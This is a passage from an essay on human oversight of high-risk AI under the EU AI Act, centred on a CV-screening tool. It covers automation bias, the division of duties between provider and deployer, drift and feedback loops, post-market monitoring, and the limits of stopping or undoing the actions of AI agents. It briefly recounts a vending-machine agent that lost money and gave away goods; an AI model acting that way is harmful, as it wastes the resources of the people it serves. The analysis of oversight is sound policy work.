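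A general warning does not help a recruiter tell good scores from bad ones, so at best it shifts the threshold for overriding the tool. A warning about a particular case, like the traffic light in the physicians' trial, can raise sensitivity. An authority assessing a vendor's measures under Article 14(4)(b) should therefore treat more frequent overrides as evidence that the measures work only if the additional overrides fall mainly on wrong outputs.

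### What a standard could require

Laux and Ruschemeier want harmonised standards to refer to the current state of research on human-AI interaction. The reference would cover all relevant biases, including algorithm aversion, and the requirement would change with the evidence. Ideally, they would apply it to deployers as well as providers. They suggest that the gold standard could be to test each oversight arrangement for automation bias, but they expect little willingness to pay for this. As an alternative, they propose a checklist of causes and remedies that psychologists have verified.

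In 2023, Walter had already asked for the law to require evidence from tests that human oversight could prevent harm in every high-risk application. He also wanted it to require feedback for overseers on their past decisions. Article 14 does not require such evidence or feedback.

A duty to follow the research would be hard to apply while the findings on explanations and time pressure conflict, because a vendor could find a study to support almost any design. Requiring tests of the actual arrangement would make such selective citation harder. The draft of EN 18229-3 includes testing for automation bias, but following a harmonised standard for Article 14 would not create a presumption that an employer complies with Article 26.

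An employer could still run a modest test. If the tool can insert fictional applications, some with known errors and some with correct scores, the employer can use the logs to count how many errors each recruiter catches and how many correct scores they change. A small test gives only a rough estimate. For example, a recruiter who catches 12 of 20 planted errors could have a true detection rate between about 40% and 80%.

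The vendor could pool the results from all its customers, if their contracts and data protection law allow it. Pooled results can help to locate the problem, though they can't establish whether bias caused a particular rejection. If recruiters at one employer do much worse than the rest, the vendor should ask about their workload and training. If recruiters at every employer miss the same errors, the screen they all use is more likely the cause.

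## What the provider cannot know about the context of use

The vendor gets pooled results from many employers only once recruiters are using the tool. Article 14(3) requires the vendor to choose the oversight measures before then, when it knows least about the people who will carry them out.

The vendor could write a better sampling rule if it knew which employer would use it. Its rule has a second recruiter read 20 random applications from the lower half of each ranking. A village school with 12 applicants for a post has only six in the lower half, so it can't follow the rule as written. A warehouse company with 400 applicants can follow it, but the rule will protect few of them. Suppose ten of the 200 people in the lower half deserved an interview. A sample of 20 will contain one of them on average. The employer must stop using the ranking if the sample contains more than two, which will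 happen only about 7% of the time.

Besides the number of applicants, the vendor doesn't know whether the employer has a second recruiter, whether many local applicants hold certificates that the tool has rarely processed, or whether the employer has to give reasons for every rejection, as a public body may. Fallback procedures also differ between employers. If stopping the tool means that one person has to read 400 applications by hand, the recruiter will hesitate to stop it, even if the stop button works well. Sterz and colleagues hold that the same oversight may be effective in one context and not in another.

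Corrêa and colleagues therefore criticise how the Act divides the work. The provider identifies all the measures without knowing what the deployer knows about the actual context, which leaves the deployer a "mere executor". The Act also does not oblige the two to cooperate. They argue that a general technical design can't cover every setting in which bias may appear, so discrimination that depends on the setting may go unaddressed. Enqvist (2023), in *'Human oversight' in the EU artificial intelligence act*, had already warned that the Commission's proposal placed too much trust in providers to secure the infrastructure for oversight.

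Calling the employer a "mere executor" goes a little far, because the employer chooses the overseers, organises their work and may add safeguards. The term is fair for the choice of measures, in which the employer has no say. Corrêa and colleagues want the provider and deployer to talk before the first use, so that the measures suit the workplace from the beginning. They don't propose handing the choice to the employer.

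### One tool in three hiring processes

Brännström, Xanthopoulou and Jiang (2026) go further in *Transparency as Answerability*, arguing that a deployment's context, not its software, makes it high-risk, and that the provider's duties should follow from what the deployer must be able to do. Their evidence comes from a municipality that commissioned an assessment of a commercial recruitment tool before adopting it. The tool interviews candidates by chat, scores their answers and ranks them. Its provider accepts that it is a high-risk system.

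The method has six steps, which Brännström, Xanthopoulou and Jiang (2026), in *Transparent Information Flow Modeling for Role-Aware AI Act Assessment*, describe as follows:

1. Sketch the decision process from documents and from interviews with the people who work in it.
2. Turn the sketch into a network of "sites", which hold information (a CV, a score), and "channels", which turn it into other information (a scoring model, a meeting). Information flows only from inputs towards outcomes.
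3. Record what each site and channel does and who is responsible for it.
4. Examine each channel for possible bias, meaning a systematic departure from what the process is supposed to do.
5. Connect the outcomes to the people they affect and to the harm they could cause.
6. Use the finished model to check transparency, oversight and traceability, and to compare each party's declared responsibilities with its actual influence.

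The researchers modelled the tool and the municipality's hiring process separately, then joined the two models to see what would change for the people involved.

*Transparency as Answerability* adds a test of what each of those people can find out. It defines a role R by three components:

R = ⟨Q, S, V⟩

Q is the set of questions that the role legitimately needs answered, each with a set of possible answers. S is what the role knows about how the process is built, and V is what it can read in actual cases, such as scores and logs. The role can answer a question about the design if S is consistent with exactly one of the possible answers, and a question about a particular case if V is. The process is transparent to the role if the role can answer every question in Q.

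For example, a recruiter may need to know whether software or an outsourced assessor scored a candidate's interview. Software scores most interviews and assessors score the rest, but the recruiter's screen does not show which scored a given interview. This matters because assessors read the whole interview, while the software scores each answer separately, so two candidates with the same total may have earned it in quite different ways.

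The municipality had been filling senior posts without AI. A recruiter and a hiring manager each scored every CV and then met to agree on a shortlist. Brännström and colleagues compared three ways of fitting the tool into that process.

| | Intake only | Scoring | Scoring with a cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the tool replaces | Application intake and the check of mandatory requirements | Also the separate scores by recruiter and manager | Also the shortlisting meeting |
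| Who considers a low-ranked candidate | Recruiter and manager | The meeting, starting from the tool's ranking | Nobody |
| Can the recruiter tell whether a candidate meets the criteria? | Yes | Partly | Not below the cut-off; partly above it |
| Can the recruiter verify equal treatment in actual cases? | Yes | Partly | No |
| Can someone handling an appeal check from the records that staff followed the procedure? | No | Partly | Partly |

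The software is the same in all three columns, but the degree of automation affects how easily someone can handle an appeal. Where the tool scores candidates, its records let that person check at least partly whether staff followed the procedure, whereas participants in the shortlisting meetings had kept little beyond personal notes. But the other questions become harder to answer, including what the decision was based on and whether the candidate's account of events is right.

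The case supports the claim about provider duties better than the claim about classification. Annex III already classifies systems by use, though by the use the provider intends. All three arrangements would rightly be high-risk, since even the lightest one turns people away. Brännström and colleagues would also like a classification on the deployer's side, but acknowledge that the Act does not work that way. Their other idea is more useful. Without visiting every customer, a vendor can find out what recruiters, personnel managers and appeals assessors generally need to know, and can design the interface to show it. Article 14(4) takes a similar approach for overseers, but it doesn't cover the person who handles an appeal.

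Many of the questions went unanswered because the provider had not disclosed the human scoring and the municipality had not kept proper minutes. Neither fault is good evidence that providers are ignorant of context, since the provider did not need to know anything about this municipality to disclose the scoring, and keeping minutes required no knowledge of the tool. Both parties corrected their faults after the assessment.

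A better example is that recruiters could not edit the scores, because the effect depends on how many applicants the customer has. With 15 it is a nuisance, but with hundreds, accepting the ranking takes so much less work than departing from it that automation bias becomes likely.

This is a single case, and the researchers themselves judged which questions each role could answer. Brännström co-owns the auditing firm that was paid for the assessment. Municipal staff reported new checkpoints and documentation routines three months later, but nobody measured whether hiring became fairer.

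### An 80% threshold and one vacancy

Context also affects how an overseer should read a provider's fairness figures. Laux and Ruschemeier use an example that they take from Langer and colleagues. A provider sets its own standard of fairness, under which the tool must select people from every group at no less than 80% of the rate for the most successful group. US agencies use the same fraction as a rule of thumb. Ten women and ten men apply for a job, and the tool selects three of the women and four of the men:

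0.30 / 0.40 = 0.75

By the provider's standard, this result is unfair.

Adding a fourth woman would raise the ratio to 1, which would be enough to pass. No selection of seven people from these two groups could pass, because the most even split is three to four, which gives a ratio of 0.75 whichever sex has more. If the seven were chosen at random, three or fewer would be women exactly half the time.

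The same ratio is much harder to attribute to chance in a larger group. The last column below gives the probability of a gap at least this large, in either direction, if sex played no part in the selection.

| Applicants | Women selected | Men selected | Ratio | Probability by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 women, 10 men | 3 | 4 | 0.75 | 100% |
| 100 women, 100 men | 30 | 40 | 0.75 | About 18% |
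| 1,000 women, 1,000 men | 300 | 400 | 0.75 | Less than 0.001% |

A recruiter usually looks at one vacancy at a time. A vendor with results from many customers, or an employer that combines several years of vacancies, could see the pattern in the bottom row, and the threshold makes sense only at that scale. If the vendor instructed employers to stop the tool whenever the ratio fell below 0.80, the employer in this example would have to stop it just because it wanted to interview seven people.

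The overseer may also have good reasons to disagree with the figure. For example, the job may require a driving licence that the remaining women don't have. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that the employer may see the numbers and still consider the process fair, and that the judgement will often be left to the overseer or a supervisor. The provider's test can also miss unfair treatment, since four women and four men would pass it even if the tool had demanded more experience from the women.

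The provider's threshold does not determine whether the employer has discriminated. Because Article 14 aims to protect fundamental rights, Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that the overseer has to consider EU non-discrimination law and does not have to follow the provider's statistical measure. Non-discrimination law has so far relied less on statistics than on context and judicial intuition.

The law also lets an employer defend an apparently neutral criterion that puts women at a particular disadvantage by showing that it serves a legitimate aim and is appropriate and necessary. A vendor can't prepare that defence in advance because it depends on the job. The vendor can offer the threshold as a warning and state how many applicants the employer needs before the warning is meaningful.

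### How far the Act answers the criticism

Article 14(3) ties oversight measures to the "context of use", so an authority could object to a vendor that gives the village school and the warehouse company the same sampling rule. But the requirement doesn't give the vendor any facts about either employer. A vendor that follows the guiding questions Punzi and colleagues wrote for recruitment tools would also check whether the deployer's measures are feasible, and whether vendor and deployer have an ongoing way to exchange feedback as new risks emerge. That is good practice, but it goes further than the wording of Article 14(3).

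Although the provider lacks those facts, Article 9(5) requires it, when reducing risks, to consider the knowledge, experience and training it can expect of the deployer, and the "presumable context" of use. This answers more of the criticism than it seems to, because much of an employer's situation is typical. Any vendor can presume that recruiters are short of time, that applicant numbers vary widely and that some customers will apply a cut-off, and it can run its trials under those conditions. But it can't presume which certificates are common in a particular region or how a particular school is staffed.

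The vendor can also set the context of use instead of guessing it. Under Article 3, the intended purpose includes "the specific context and conditions of use" that the provider states in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation. The vendor could therefore limit the tool to vacancies with at least 50 applicants and to employers with two or more recruiters. The school would then know before buying that the tool is not meant for it, and an employer that ignored the limits would breach its duty to follow the instructions.

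This is the Act's best answer to the criticism, but vendors lose customers with every condition, so they have a reason to describe the context broadly. A provider can also use the stated purpose to shift responsibility. The municipality's provider declared that its tool only supports recruiters and does not decide who gets the job. Brännström and colleagues object that a provider whose tool supplies the basis for a decision cannot disclaim all responsibility for the outcome. Using a cut-off, so that nobody considers the low-ranked candidates, probably falls outside the declared purpose. But a provider can easily foresee that customers will use a ranking this way, and Article 14(2) covers foreseeable misuse as well as intended use.

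Article 27 is the only one of these provisions that deals with the actual context. It requires a fundamental rights impact assessment from public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and deployers that use AI to assess creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. The duty does not cover systems for critical infrastructure. The municipality and a private school that provides a public service would have to do the assessment, but the private employer in the CV-screening example would not.

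The deployer must complete the assessment before it first uses the system, and update it when the relevant facts change. In similar cases, it may rely on an earlier assessment, including one by the provider. The assessment must describe the process in which the deployer will use the system, how long and how often it will do so, the groups of people likely to be affected, the specific risks to them, and what the deployer will do if those risks materialise. It must also describe how the deployer implements the human oversight measures according to the instructions for use. The deployer then notifies the market surveillance authority of the results.

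Article 27 requires the deployer, which knows the context of use, to describe how it applies the oversight measures, but only after the provider has fixed them. It does not require the deployer to assess whether the measures suit the workplace, or to send its description to the provider.

A deployer can get more out of the exercise by doing it before signing the contract. The municipality had its tool assessed before integrating it, and the provider then had to disclose which candidates human assessors had scored. This is roughly the early exchange that Corrêa and colleagues want, although it depended on both parties being willing.

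### Why the provider should still do most of the design

The criticism does not show that every employer should design its own oversight. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* points out that measuring how many errors recruiters catch requires people who can run and interpret user studies. Small businesses often can't afford an AI compliance department, and the paper warns that legal uncertainty could hold back their use of AI. Suppose a proper trial takes 400 hours. A vendor with 200 customers would spend two hours per customer, but if each customer ran its own trial, the total would be 80,000 hours, and many of the trials would be poor.

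Despite their criticism, Brännström and colleagues accept that the division between provider and deployer reflects useful differences in access, expertise and control, and that it suits both off-the-shelf purchases and custom development. Their case also shows how much work the alternative would take. The municipality had extensive internal guidelines and an outside auditor, and the work still took more than ten hours of interviews before anyone could analyse the result. They also report that many deployers struggle to explain what transparency they owe to others, and a village school that hires two teachers a year can't be expected to do better.

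These savings apply only to what customers have in common. A vendor that has tested its warnings and explanations well has done that work for all its customers, at least those with similar users. Repeating the tests would reveal nothing about one employer's staffing or fallback procedures, and *How to Test for Compliance* cautions that findings may not transfer from one context to another.

The vendor could still allow for some of these differences by leaving blanks in its instructions. Its sampling rule could require the second recruiter to read the whole lower half when it contains 20 people or fewer, and otherwise to read a sample that grows with the number of applicants. The school and the warehouse company would each fill in their own numbers, and the vendor would not need to know them. This works for circumstances the vendor expects to vary. If the tool misreads a regional certificate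 the vendor has never heard of, the instructions will have no blank for it, and the employer has no reason to mention it until someone notices that good applicants keep ending up at the bottom of the list.

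## When the system or its surroundings change after handover

Instructions that suit an employer at first can stop suiting it later. The provider may replace the tool's model, the employer may find a new use for the tool, or applicants may start writing their CVs differently. Such changes are one reason for the criticism that the Act splits oversight too strictly. The provider chooses the oversight measures before the system goes on sale and without seeing the workplace.

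Article 14(3) requires the provider to identify every oversight measure before the system goes on the market or into service, even though Article 3(1) says an AI system "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment", meaning it can change its behaviour while people are using it, for example by continuing to learn. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) lists adaptiveness, alongside autonomy, among the things the measures must match, but the word does not appear in Article 14 in Osborne Clarke's copy of the amended text.

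Other provisions continue to apply after handover. Article 14(1) requires that people can oversee the system for as long as it is in use, and Article 15(1) requires it to perform consistently throughout its lifecycle. Article 9 makes risk management a continuous process. The strength of the criticism depends on whether a change makes anybody review the oversight measures again, which varies with the kind of change.

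| Change | Example | Who probably notices first | Who must act | Does anyone have to review the oversight measures? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planned learning | The tool retrains every month within limits the vendor set before sale | The vendor, or nobody | Nobody, while the tool stays within the limits | Not because of the change |
| Unplanned update | The vendor switches to a new language model | The vendor | The vendor | Yes, if the update is a substantial modification |
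| Change by the deployer | The employer retrains the tool on its own hiring records | The employer | The employer, if it has become the provider | Yes, if the employer has become the provider |
| Drift | Applicants start writing CVs with chatbots | The recruiter or the vendor | The employer monitors, the vendor corrects | Only if monitoring reveals a problem |

### Learning within planned limits

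Suppose the vendor designs the tool to retrain every month on employers' decisions. Article 43(4) allows this without a new conformity assessment if the vendor determined the changes to the tool and its performance at the initial assessment and described them in the technical documentation. The instructions for use must also describe them. The vendor could, for example, commit to an accuracy of at least 88% and limit how far retraining may shift women's scores relative to men's. If the vendor did not foresee and test the learning, *AI Agents Under EU Law* treats any resulting change in behaviour as a potential substantial modification.

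This arrangement keeps the tool within known limits, but it does less for the recruiter, who has learned from experience where the tool goes wrong. Ferrario and Hatherley (2026), in *Update Opacity*, discuss cases where even an expert cannot say why an updated model gives a different output for the same input. They point out that many changes the Act permits can still alter how people ought to read and rely on a system's output.

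This can harm applicants even when the tool improves. Suppose the recruiter knows that the tool handles foreign degrees badly, so they reread every application with one. They catch every error in those files and none in the others.

| Per 1,000 applications | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the tool | 91% | 93% |
| Errors in applications with foreign degrees | 55 | 10 |
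| Errors in other applications | 35 | 60 |
| Errors that remain after the recruiter's check | 35 | 60 |

The new version makes 20 fewer errors than the old one, but 25 more errors get past the recruiter, who is still checking the old version's weak spot. The tool has stayed within its limits, so no provision requires a new assessment.

The vendor could tell recruiters about every change, but Ferrario and Hatherley warn that this would overload them. They propose that the provider first list the qualities that make the system trustworthy, such as accuracy or robustness, each with a way to measure it. At any time t, the measurements form a list of numbers m(t), and a function L sorts that list into one of a few levels:

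T(t) = L(m(t))

In the toy example, accuracy is the only quality considered, and the boundaries between the three levels are 0.68 and 0.9. A move to another level calls for action, such as a new assessment or a return to the earlier version, but small movements within a level do not, which avoids false alarms when accuracy fluctuates. A separate set of thresholds determines which changes within a level users should be told about.

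The CV-screening tool stays in the top level throughout the invented example because its accuracy never falls to 0.9. The vendor would nevertheless tell recruiters that most errors now occur outside the files with foreign degrees. Recruiters need to know this, and a notice that accuracy has risen to 93% would, if anything, mislead them.

Ferrario and Hatherley accept that no single method determines the right measures and thresholds, and that providers must justify their choices case by case. The Act does not require such notices. Article 13(3)(c) requires the vendor to describe planned changes in the instructions, but the instructions are written before the sale. If they say that the tool "retrains monthly", the recruiter cannot learn from that where next year's errors will be.

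### Updates the vendor did not plan

If the vendor replaces the tool's language model with a newer one, it must check whether the change is a substantial modification. Under Article 3(23), it is one if the vendor did not foresee or plan the change in the initial conformity assessment and the change either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the intended purpose. Article 43(4) then requires a new conformity assessment, even if the only users are employers that already have the tool. The assessment covers Article 14, so the vendor has to examine its oversight measures again.

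It is not entirely clear when a change counts as a substantial modification. Ferrario's *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (2026) quotes Recital 128, under which a change that "may affect" compliance, such as a new operating system or software architecture, creates a new AI system. Article 3(23) is narrower because the change must actually affect compliance. The article prevails over the recital, but a cautious vendor would treat a new language model as a substantial modification. Punzi and colleagues' checklist for recruitment tools also lists a new version of the underlying model as a possible substantial modification, and contrasts it with adjusting settings within pre-approved ranges.

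The vendor of a recruitment tool decides for itself whether an update requires a new assessment. It has an incentive to find its updates minor, because otherwise it must repeat the assessment. But to know whether the new model affects compliance with Article 14, it has to test whether recruiters can still interpret the scores and catch errors. A conscientious vendor therefore reviews its oversight measures to some extent even when it concludes that no new assessment is necessary.

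Changes to the screen can also require a new assessment. Ferrario and Hatherley include new explanations, new stop procedures and revised oversight roles among the changes that can require one. Moving the score above the CV may seem trivial to a software team, but it could make recruiters less likely to form their own view before seeing the score.

Sometimes the vendor doesn't know about the update either, because it built its tool on another company's model and that company changed the model without telling it. Punzi and colleagues therefore want providers to treat model updates outside their control as a risk, and suggest version control and tests that compare results before and after a change. Article 25(4) already requires a written agreement between the vendor and its supplier about information and technical access, and the vendor should use it to demand notice of updates.

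A vendor with an older tool has a further reason not to change it. Under Recital 39 of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), tools already on sale when the high-risk rules start lose their exemption if their design changes significantly. Adding a better override function could end the exemption, if the change is significant enough.

### Changes the employer makes

Under Article 25(1), an employer becomes a provider in three situations. The first is when it puts its own name on the tool. The second is when it makes a substantial modification to a system that stays high-risk, for example by retraining the CV-screening tool on its own hiring records in a way that affects compliance. The third is when it changes the purpose of a system that was not high-risk so that it becomes high-risk, which could happen if a manager starts ranking applicants with the company's general-purpose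 chatbot.

The employer then has to carry out a conformity assessment and choose the oversight measures. This partly answers the critics, because the company that knows the workplace now designs the oversight. However, few employers can run the necessary trials, and the original vendor is no longer the provider of that particular system. Article 25(2) reduces this problem by requiring the vendor to cooperate by supplying technical documentation, disclosing known limitations and failure modes, and giving the employer access for testing.

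A company has no duty to cooperate if it has clearly specified that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one. This exception suits the maker of the chatbot better than the vendor of the CV-screening tool, because that tool is already high-risk. So if the manager improvises a ranking with the chatbot, the employer may take on all of a provider's obligations with little information to help meet them.

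Employers have a reason to stay below the threshold for substantial modification. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) predicts that some will steer a model through text prompts instead of training it further on examples, and argue that this is not a substantial modification even if the effect is the same. That argument should fail, because the definition in Article 3(23) depends on how a change affects compliance or purpose, not on the technique. But anyone, including an authority, can easily overlook a few extra lines in a prompt.

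The law is less clear about an employer that leaves the software untouched and uses it to rank its own staff for promotion. Article 25(1)(c) does not apply, since the tool was already high-risk. Article 25(1)(b) requires a substantial modification, which Article 3(23) defines as "a change to an AI system". Ferrario and Hatherley treat a change of intended purpose as a substantial modification, which would make the employer the provider. On a narrower reading, the system has not changed, so the employer has only breached its duty to follow the instructions, and nobody has to design oversight for promotions. The narrower reading is closer to the wording, though it protects staff less.

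### The same tool, different applicants

Drift occurs when the system stays the same but the people, data or practices around it change. It is never a substantial modification, however bad the results become, because nobody has changed the system.

Who can detect a change depends on what has changed. If thousands of applicants have a chatbot rewrite their CVs to match the job description, the scores will rise and bunch together. A vendor that receives the scores can detect this remotely. Ferrario and Hatherley describe the usual method, which compares recent inputs with reference data, often the training data, and raises an alarm when the difference exceeds a threshold. They add that a fixed threshold often works badly where conditions keep changing.

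A change in the job itself is harder to detect from outside the workplace. Suppose a warehouse installs robots, and experience with forklifts no longer predicts who will do well. The applications and scores look the same as before. Only the employer, which knows how its new staff are doing, can tell that the ranking is no longer useful. Article 26(4) requires it to supply a relevant job description, but rewriting the description helps only if the problem lies there, not if the model itself gives too much weight to forklift experience.

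The vendor's sampling rule would detect some drift. At the warehouse company, where ten people in the lower half of the ranking deserved an interview, the sample had about a 7% chance of triggering a stop. If drift doubles their number to 20, the chance rises to about 32%. Over five such vacancies, the chance of at least one stop rises from about 29% to about 86%. The employer will probably get a warning, but it may take several vacancies, and a single stop doesn't prove that anything has changed.

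Article 27(2) requires public bodies and the other deployers that must assess the impact on fundamental rights to keep that assessment up to date, which gives them another occasion to notice drift. Updating the assessment's description of their oversight does not change the measures the provider specified.

These changes can happen together. Ferrario gives the example of a triage system in a hospital's emergency department. An outbreak of respiratory disease brings in many older patients, who differ from the patients in the development data. The provider retrains the model overnight for about a month, adds fairness constraints and introduces a new kind of explanation. The hospital's own engineers make further changes that the provider does not supervise. Accuracy remains stable, and the provider insists that the system is still the same. But the clinicians find that the explanations no longer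 help them talk to patients' families, and some stop trusting the system.

The clinicians noticed the problem first, and the accuracy figures did not reveal it. It would also be hard to say which company or department had to repair the system, because the provider and the hospital had both changed it. Under Ferrario's test, it would count as a new system unless the provider had planned for the changes. Under the Act, the answer would depend on whether the changes affected compliance, which nobody in the example had checked.

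### When the tool learns from its own overseers

A tool that learns from recruiters' decisions may be learning from its own rankings. If it ranks an applicant low and the recruiter never opens the file, the tool records a rejection. At the next retraining, that rejection is treated as evidence that the low ranking was right.

Under Article 15(4), providers of systems that continue to learn must develop them to eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence the input for future operations. They must also mitigate any such feedback loops.

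A simple model shows why the recruiter's independence matters here. Suppose men and women are equally qualified and recruiters without the tool would choose them equally often. Let b be the share of the tool's recommendations that go to men, and r the recruiters' reliance on it, from 0 (they ignore it) to 1 (they copy it). Men's share of the interviews is then:

s = 0.5 + r × (b − 0.5)

If retraining teaches the tool to reproduce these choices, s becomes the next version's b. With b at 74% and r at 0.5, the share falls to 62%, then 56%, then 53%, so the recruiters gradually correct the tool. With r at 1, the share stays at 74%. Wilson and colleagues' participants were close to this second case, since 75% of their choices went in the direction of a simulated bias of 74%. Bias could be worse after real retraining than in this model, because a tool that turns a slight preference into a strict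 ranking can amplify that preference.

The vendor has the duty to break the loop, although the reliance develops at the employer. Its sampling rule gives it a practical way to do this, because the second recruiter does not see the scores and so is not directly influenced by the tool. An employer with 60 vacancies produces up to 1,200 of these blind judgements a year. If the vendor extended the sample to the upper half of the ranking, it could retrain on the blind judgements alone, or at least compare them with the choices of recruiters who saw the scores.

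Overrides are another useful but limited source. They record where a recruiter disagreed with the tool, but only for files the recruiter has opened, so they provide little information about the bottom of the list. Punzi and colleagues ask providers whether they use such disagreements in updates. The vendor should also document how overseers' actions influence the learning, as *AI Agents Under EU Law* recommends. Otherwise a recruiter who corrects a score for one vacancy may not know that the correction also changes the tool for the next.

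### How news gets back to the vendor

The Act contains a route by which a provider can learn from use and correct its system. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) treats Articles 20, 26(5) and 72 as its main parts. Suppose a region introduces a new vocational certificate that the CV-screening tool cannot interpret, so that people who hold it end up at the bottom of the ranking. If everything works, the following happens:

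1. The employer notices. Article 26(5) requires it to monitor the tool "on the basis of the instructions for use". Its second recruiter follows the sampling rule and keeps finding good applicants with the new certificate.
2. The employer tells the vendor. Article 26(5) requires this "where relevant". If the employer has reason to think that the tool may endanger fundamental rights even when recruiters follow the instructions, for example because most holders of the certificate belong to an ethnic minority, it must also tell the market surveillance authority and suspend use.
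3. The vendor investigates. Article 72 requires it to collect and analyse data on the tool's performance throughout its lifetime and to evaluate whether the tool still meets the high-risk requirements. The logs that employers keep under Article 26(6) can show whether the same thing is happening elsewhere.
4. The vendor reports a serious incident, if there has been one. The term includes a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights, so unlawful discrimination qualifies. Article 73 sets a general limit of 15 days after the vendor or, where applicable, the employer becomes aware of it. Before informing the authority, the vendor may not alter the tool in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes.
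5. The vendor corrects the tool. Under Article 20, a provider with reason to think that its system does not comply must immediately repair, withdraw, disable or recall it, and inform deployers. The repair may itself be an unplanned change that requires a new conformity assessment.

This route can fail at the start if the instructions do not say what to watch, because an employer can then monitor the tool "on the basis of" them without watching anything in particular. The European Commission's summary of Article 26 omits that phrase and tells deployers to monitor the system's operation, but the summary is not binding. A vendor whose instructions lack this detail therefore also gets less information about the tool. That may suit the vendor, because it has to correct the tool only when it has reason to think something is wrong.

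The vendor may also not receive information that the employer holds. Article 72 refers to data that deployers "may" provide, and Article 26(5) leaves the employer to judge what is relevant. Neither plainly obliges the employer to hand over its logs. If the tool runs on the vendor's servers, the vendor may already have them, but if it runs on the employer's, its access depends on the contract. The minimum retention period is six months, but an employer often needs a year to find out whether somebody was a good hire. By then it may have deleted the records of how the tool ranked the people it turned down.

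Some problems are never serious enough to trigger the stronger duties. The recruiter who still checks only foreign degrees after the tool has changed is overseeing it badly, but nobody would call that a serious incident, and the employer may not see it as a risk. Gradual drift may not trigger them either, because there is no particular date on which something went wrong.

Finally, a correction may not reach everybody who needs it. Ferrario finds no test in the Act for whether two stand-alone high-risk systems count as the same system at a given time. This matters if the vendor sells its tool through resellers under different names, or retrains it separately for each customer. When one employer reports a fault, the vendor and the authority have no clear rule for which other versions they must treat as faulty.

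A binding template could have closed some of these gaps. The Act originally required the Commission to adopt one for providers' monitoring plans by 2 February 2026, with a list of what the plans had to include. The Omnibus replaced this with guidance, including a voluntary template, due by 2 September 2027. The change is meant to give providers more flexibility to design monitoring that suits their organisation (Recital 41). An insulin pump and a CV screener do need different monitoring, but the Commission has given up the chance to require every plan to cover, for instance, how often overseers override the system and whether they still catch its errors. The deadline for the guidance is also only three months before the rules start to apply to providers of Annex III systems.

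### A standing exchange between vendor and employer

The provider's duties after sale answer part of the criticism. The provider identifies the oversight measures before sale, but Article 72 requires it to keep checking that the system meets Article 14, and Article 20 requires it to act if the system does not. If the provider learns that recruiters have stopped catching errors, it cannot defend its measures by pointing out that they passed in 2027. After a substantial modification, the whole assessment must be repeated.

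The criticism still largely holds for planned learning and drift. Neither leads to a new assessment, so the oversight measures are reviewed only if someone notices a problem and reports it. The employer is often best placed to notice, but its duty to look for problems is only as specific as the vendor's instructions. It can add its own safeguards, but only the vendor can revise the measures in the instructions.

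The toolkit in Punzi and colleagues' paper on recruitment tools includes a possible remedy. One of its 488 questions is whether the provider has an ongoing feedback mechanism with the deployer "to refine oversight measures as new risks emerge". Through such a mechanism, the two companies could revise the oversight measures as well as report software faults. It would also continue the conversation that Corrêa and colleagues want them to have before the first use.

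The paper does not specify how the mechanism should work, but other questions in the toolkit suggest some of its parts. These cover whether the provider logs overrides, how provider and deployer divide log analysis, whether the logging system tracks applicants' appeals, and whether the provider can add newly discovered circumstances to the instructions. The vendor and the employer could use these parts to build a short quarterly exchange. The employer would report how many good applicants the second recruiter found in the samples and what recruiters had noticed. The vendor would report what had changed in the tool and where its errors now occurred, and would adjust the sampling rule if necessary.

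The exchange would add perhaps an hour a quarter for an employer that already does the sampling. The vendor would learn about the regional certificate within months, and the recruiter would hear that foreign degrees were no longer the main problem. It would not help much with a fault neither side was looking for. The evidence for it is also thin, as Punzi and colleagues have not yet tested their toolkit with users. Their questions are for providers, so they create no duty for an employer to take part.

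Article 72 gives the exchange a better legal basis than the wording of Article 14(3) suggests. Article 14(3) covers only measures the provider identifies before sale, but monitoring under Article 72 is meant to let the provider evaluate "continuous compliance" with Article 14, which it can hardly do without knowing how recruiters use those measures. The provider could therefore include the exchange in its monitoring plan and make taking part a condition in its instructions for use. A large employer could insist on an exchange in its contract, but a village school probably would not think to ask for one. The Commission could recommend the exchange as the default in its guidance on monitoring plans.

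## AI agents and oversight designed in advance

A quarterly exchange between vendor and employer suits a tool that ranks applications and then waits for a recruiter. It is too slow for an AI agent, a system that plans and carries out many steps towards a goal with little human input, using other software such as email or a calendar.

The Act has no separate category for agents. According to the European Commission's help desk page *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, the Act's definitions of AI systems and general-purpose AI models cover them. An agent for a high-risk use must therefore meet Article 14 like any other high-risk system, though the Commission calls its views on agents "only preliminary".

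Suppose the vendor of the CV-screening tool also sells a recruitment agent, and the employer tells it to find a warehouse supervisor by the end of the month. The agent searches a professional network for suitable candidates, ranks them, writes to the best, books interviews and sends rejections. *AI Agents Under EU Law* classifies a very similar agent as high-risk under point 4(a) of Annex III.

### Why agents strain the division most

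The vendor of the screening tool at least knows that it compares a CV with a job description, but what the agent does depends on the goal, tools and data that the employer gives it. If the employer connects it to a shared mailbox, for example, it can write to customers and suppliers as well as to candidates.

Gardhouse and colleagues argue that AI model developers cannot fully anticipate risks that arise only when a model runs with particular tools in a particular setting. The agent's vendor has the same problem when customers choose the tools. If it offers 12 connections, and the employer can switch each one off, allow it with approval or allow it outright, there are 3¹² = 531,441 configurations. The vendor can test each type of action, but it can't test every configuration with recruiters.

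An agent's performance also depends on the people around it. Gardhouse and colleagues recount how the AI company Anthropic had its model Claude run an office vending machine. After improvements, the system did much better in Anthropic's own offices, but at the Wall Street Journal's headquarters it lost more than $1,000 and gave away a games console. This is only an anecdote from 2025, and models have improved since, but it shows that a good result in the provider's own offices may be a poor guide to how an agent will perform in a customer's.

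### Seeing, stopping and undoing

According to Gardhouse and colleagues, Article 14(4) assumes that overseers can follow a system's behaviour in real time and halt or reverse its actions. Agents may work too fast for people to follow, and people have a limited understanding of how agents reach decisions. An emergency stop works only if somebody can specify in advance what should trigger it. A rollback needs a safe state to return to, which may not exist after an irreversible action.

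How far these assumptions fail depends on the action.

| Action by the recruitment agent | Can the recruiter notice a mistake in time? | Can anyone undo it? |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves a suitable person out of its search | Hardly, because the person appears on no list | Yes, while the job is open |
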